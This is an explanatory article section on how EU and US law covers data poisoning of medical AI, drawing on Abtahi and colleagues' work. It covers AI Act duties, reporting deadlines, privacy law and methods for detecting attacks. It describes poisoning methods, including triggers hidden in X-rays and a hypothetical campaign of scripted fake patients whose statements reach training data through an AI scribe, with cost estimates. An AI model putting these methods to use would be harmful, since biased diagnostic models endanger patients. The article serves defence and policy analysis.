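Abtahi and colleagues write that the AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is literally correct. Article 15(5) requires measures against poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a test, a number of poisoned samples or a pass mark. The legislators could have required adversarial testing, as they explicitly did in Article 55 for the most powerful general-purpose models.

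The statement would be misleading if a reader took it to mean that manufacturers can ignore poisoning. Article 13 requires them to state the level of cybersecurity they have tested the system against, and a manufacturer could hardly show that its measures detect poisoning without trying them on poisoned data. In a Karolinska Institutet interview, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi acknowledged that the Act includes requirements directly relevant to poisoning. The real gap is the lack of a common standard, so one manufacturer could test its defences with conspicuous white squares and another with well-hidden triggers, and both could claim to comply.

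Medical devices must also meet the EU's older Medical Device Regulation. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, has published non-binding guidance on how this regulation and the AI Act apply together. According to MDCG (2025), the device regulation does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the AI Act fills that gap. The guidance advises manufacturers to take measures against data poisoning and model poisoning.

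### When the EU rules apply, and to which models

Article 15(5) of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace AI Act duties |
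| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans for AI on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, but not medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe said the device industry was disappointed because it had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties for devices if device law protects patients equally well. It would be hard to argue that it does so for poisoning, which the device regulation doesn't mention.

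Some products may be exempt for much longer. If the first copy of a triage product goes on sale before August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15(5) until its design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new images counts as such a change. The 2030 deadline might end this exemption for public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

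Article 15(5) of the AI Act may not cover a model that a hospital builds for itself. The device regulation allows hospitals to make devices for their own use under certain conditions, for example if no product on the market meets their patients' needs. MDCG does not count these in-house devices as high-risk under the AI Act's rules for regulated products. The hospital's own X-ray triage model could therefore be exempt, although it would be covered if a vendor sold it.

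The hospital could still take on a manufacturer's duties in two ways. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a model that reorders a radiologist's reading list might count as one. The hospital would also become the legal provider of a commercial high-risk product if it substantially modified the product, which could include retraining it in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned. The original manufacturer would then usually have to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing.

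### What the AI Act will require of hospitals

Once the high-risk duties apply, a hospital must monitor a high-risk product according to the manufacturer's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the product presents a risk, it must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use of the product.

The duty to suspend could conflict with patients' interests. The corrupted triage model that still flagged 75% of collapsed lungs was much better for patients than no triage. The duty concerns risks beyond what is reasonable for a product's purpose, so the hospital might argue that a model that still shortens waiting times doesn't present such a risk. No authority or court has tested this argument, and a hospital doesn't need it if it can return to a clean earlier version.

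The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to discover, so that minimum could be too short.

### Who has to report an attack

Suppose an intruder changes labels in a hospital's archive. A commercial triage product that the vendor retrained on this archive then misses ten collapsed lungs, and one patient suffers serious harm. Several reporting rules could apply:

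| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Hospital to manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | 10 working days |
| US device reporting | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| HIPAA breach rule | Hospital to affected patients and the health department | 60 days at most for patients |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to national authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
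| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Manufacturer to national authority, only for breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days |
| NIS2 | Hospital to national cybersecurity authority | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report in a month |
| GDPR | Hospital to data protection authority | 72 hours |

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive. It covers most medium-sized and large healthcare providers through national laws and requires them to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.

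The device rules depend on harm to patients, so they may apply only long after the attack. US hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that didn't seriously hurt anyone. The EU's device regulation is broader. It also requires manufacturers to report incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, and significant increases in less serious incidents.

Security rules can apply earlier. Under the GDPR, unlawful alteration of personal data is a breach even if nobody copies the data. The hospital would have to report the changed labels within 72 hours of discovering them, unless the changes were unlikely to put patients' rights at risk. NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause considerable damage but haven't yet.

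For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting rule adds little because it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. It would matter most for an attack like the hypothetical one that makes a pneumonia detector miss cases in one demographic group, which could be unlawful discrimination. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the rule has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions defining them don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so the rule probably has little effect before then.

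A hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the manufacturer "immediately", which the Commission interpreted in draft guidance as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Until the manufacturer has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

Reporting can also help an investigation. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand full access to a manufacturer's training, validation and test data, which a hospital can rarely get. But the authorities would need a reason to look for poisoning, and a hospital might report the missed cases as an ordinary malfunction. Abtahi and colleagues therefore recommend a reporting scheme specifically for suspected manipulation of medical AI.

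### Hundreds of fake patients

Privacy law matters most when no single record looks suspicious. In one hypothetical scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. For example, recruits from one demographic group might report unusual heart symptoms, call them "probably just stress" and add that they "started after changing my diet". An AI scribe, a program that writes notes from conversations, adds these statements to the records. When the health system retrains its models on those records, the models start to underestimate heart disease in that group.

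The researchers estimate that the recruits would cost $20,000 to $200,000 in total. They have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent for it. The scenario also depends on hundreds of people keeping a secret, and on the scribe recording the trigger phrases instead of leaving them out of its summary. But nobody would have to break into anything, and a doctor who saw one of these patients would have no reason to suspect an attack.

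Comparing records could reveal the pattern. Suppose the health system has 50,000 visits for chest symptoms in 18 months. If 2% of patients mention stress and 1% independently mention a change of diet, about 10 should mention both. Adding 300 recruits who mention both would raise that to about 310. A program could find this by counting pairs of phrases, but it would have to read thousands of patients' notes. It would also find innocent patterns, such as patients repeating a popular article about diet and stress.

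### What HIPAA and the GDPR allow

Abtahi and colleagues describe a legal paradox in which a hospital needs grounds to compare patients' records but may be able to get evidence for those grounds only by comparing them. They also point out that anti-discrimination law limits what a hospital can do with patients it finds suspicious.

The paradox seems weaker for a US hospital searching its own records. HIPAA lets hospitals use patient data without patients' permission for "health care operations", including quality assessment and fraud detection. The researchers mention ethics-board approval, removing identities and data-use agreements as conditions, but these mainly concern research and sharing. The hospital must still limit analysts' access to the data they need.

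Sharing data between hospitals is harder. HIPAA allows one hospital to give another a patient's data for quality assessment or fraud detection if both have treated that patient. Two hospitals could therefore share data about a recruit who visited both, but they couldn't use this permission to pool all their patients' records.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and an additional ground for health data. Abtahi and colleagues suggest the hospital's legitimate interests as the basis and public health as the additional ground. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public hospital may need a different basis. The public health ground depends on a national or EU law that permits the use, so whether it applies can differ between countries.

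NIS2 provides some support for monitoring because, according to its introductory text, security monitoring can be part of complying with a legal obligation. But its examples of the data involved are internet addresses and time stamps, not medical histories, so it is a stronger basis for searching access logs than for comparing what patients told their doctors.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. This would apply to a program that refused appointments to patients flagged as suspicious, but probably not to one that sends 300 visits to an analyst, provided the analyst reviews them properly. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

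Because of these exceptions, Abtahi and colleagues call the barriers operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal ones. A hospital can search for coordinated visits if it writes a monitoring procedure, documents its legal basis and makes sure the search doesn't discriminate. The researchers say most institutions still avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

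A hospital can avoid much of the conflict by separating treatment from training. It can protect its models by leaving suspicious visits out of the training data until someone has checked them, without accusing patients or refusing them care. A false alarm then does no direct harm to a real patient, but leaving out too many visits from one group could make the model less accurate for that group.

The July amendment to the AI Act allows hospitals that use high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital that checks whether its model misses more cases in one ethnic group might also discover poisoning that looks like bias.

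### Finding attacks with less patient data

A hospital has several ways to reduce how much patient information its analysts and partners see:

| Method | What others see | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised logs | Events with a code instead of the patient's name | Bulk label changes, repeated visits | Unusual details can still identify a patient |
| Shared counts | Each hospital's totals | A fall in sensitivity after an update | Small counts can identify patients |
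| Masked counts | Only the combined total | The same fall, even with few cases per hospital | Can't show which hospital is affected |
| Secure workspace | Detailed records in a controlled system | Scripted histories, unknown triggers | Needs a legal basis and slow approvals |

Pseudonymised logs suit the hospital's own security team. Each patient gets a random code, and someone outside the team keeps the list that links codes to names. An analyst can then see that one account changed 250 patients' labels without learning who the patients are. If the changes look suspicious, a clinician can ask for the names. Pseudonymisation reduces the risk to patients, but the GDPR still treats the logs as personal data when the hospital holds them, so the hospital still needs a legal basis for using them.

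Shared counts are often enough to detect a faulty product. Fifty hospitals that each confirm two collapsed lungs a month in a patient group could report how many the model missed, without sending any records. But health statistics often leave out very small numbers to protect patients, and a rule that withheld counts below five would remove nearly all of these reports.

Masking solves this problem. Suppose three hospitals have missed 2, 0 and 3 cases. They agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 14, −9 and −5, and each hospital adds one of these to its count. They send 16, −9 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 5. With a suitable protocol, the recipient learns the total but not any hospital's count.

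Another option is to add random noise to each count, but this works badly with so few cases. If each of the 50 hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 10. A sound model would miss about 10 of the 100 cases a month and a faulty one about 20, so the noise would be about as large as the difference between the two models. Adding the noise once, to the masked total, would keep the standard deviation at 1.4.

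Counts can't reveal an unknown trigger. For X-rays, hospitals could compare only the corners and borders of missed cases, after checking that these contain no names or dates, which might reveal a repeated mark without exposing the rest of the image. Scripted histories are harder to find because the suspicious part is the medical story itself, so analysts may need to review detailed records in a secure workspace.

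### The European Health Data Space

The EU is building something similar on a much larger scale. The European Health Data Space, a law adopted in 2025, will let researchers and authorities apply to use health data from all 27 member states. Most of these rules take effect in March 2029. National access bodies will decide on applications, and approved users will analyse the data in secure systems. Public authorities can apply for purposes that include patient safety, so they might be able to look for coordinated visits that no single hospital could recognise.

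The same system could spread an attack. Abtahi and colleagues expect it to connect data on about 450 million people through federated learning, and warn that three to five compromised member states could poison a joint model. They think privacy protections could delay detection by 12 to 24 months. These figures are estimates, and the law doesn't require federated learning. An attack through one compromised hospital or access body seems more likely than one through several countries.

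The researchers also see an advantage in having 27 different health systems. If a joint model performed much worse in one country than in others with similar patients, the difference could prompt an investigation. The European Commission must adopt the main implementing rules by March 2027, and the researchers want those rules to require robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.
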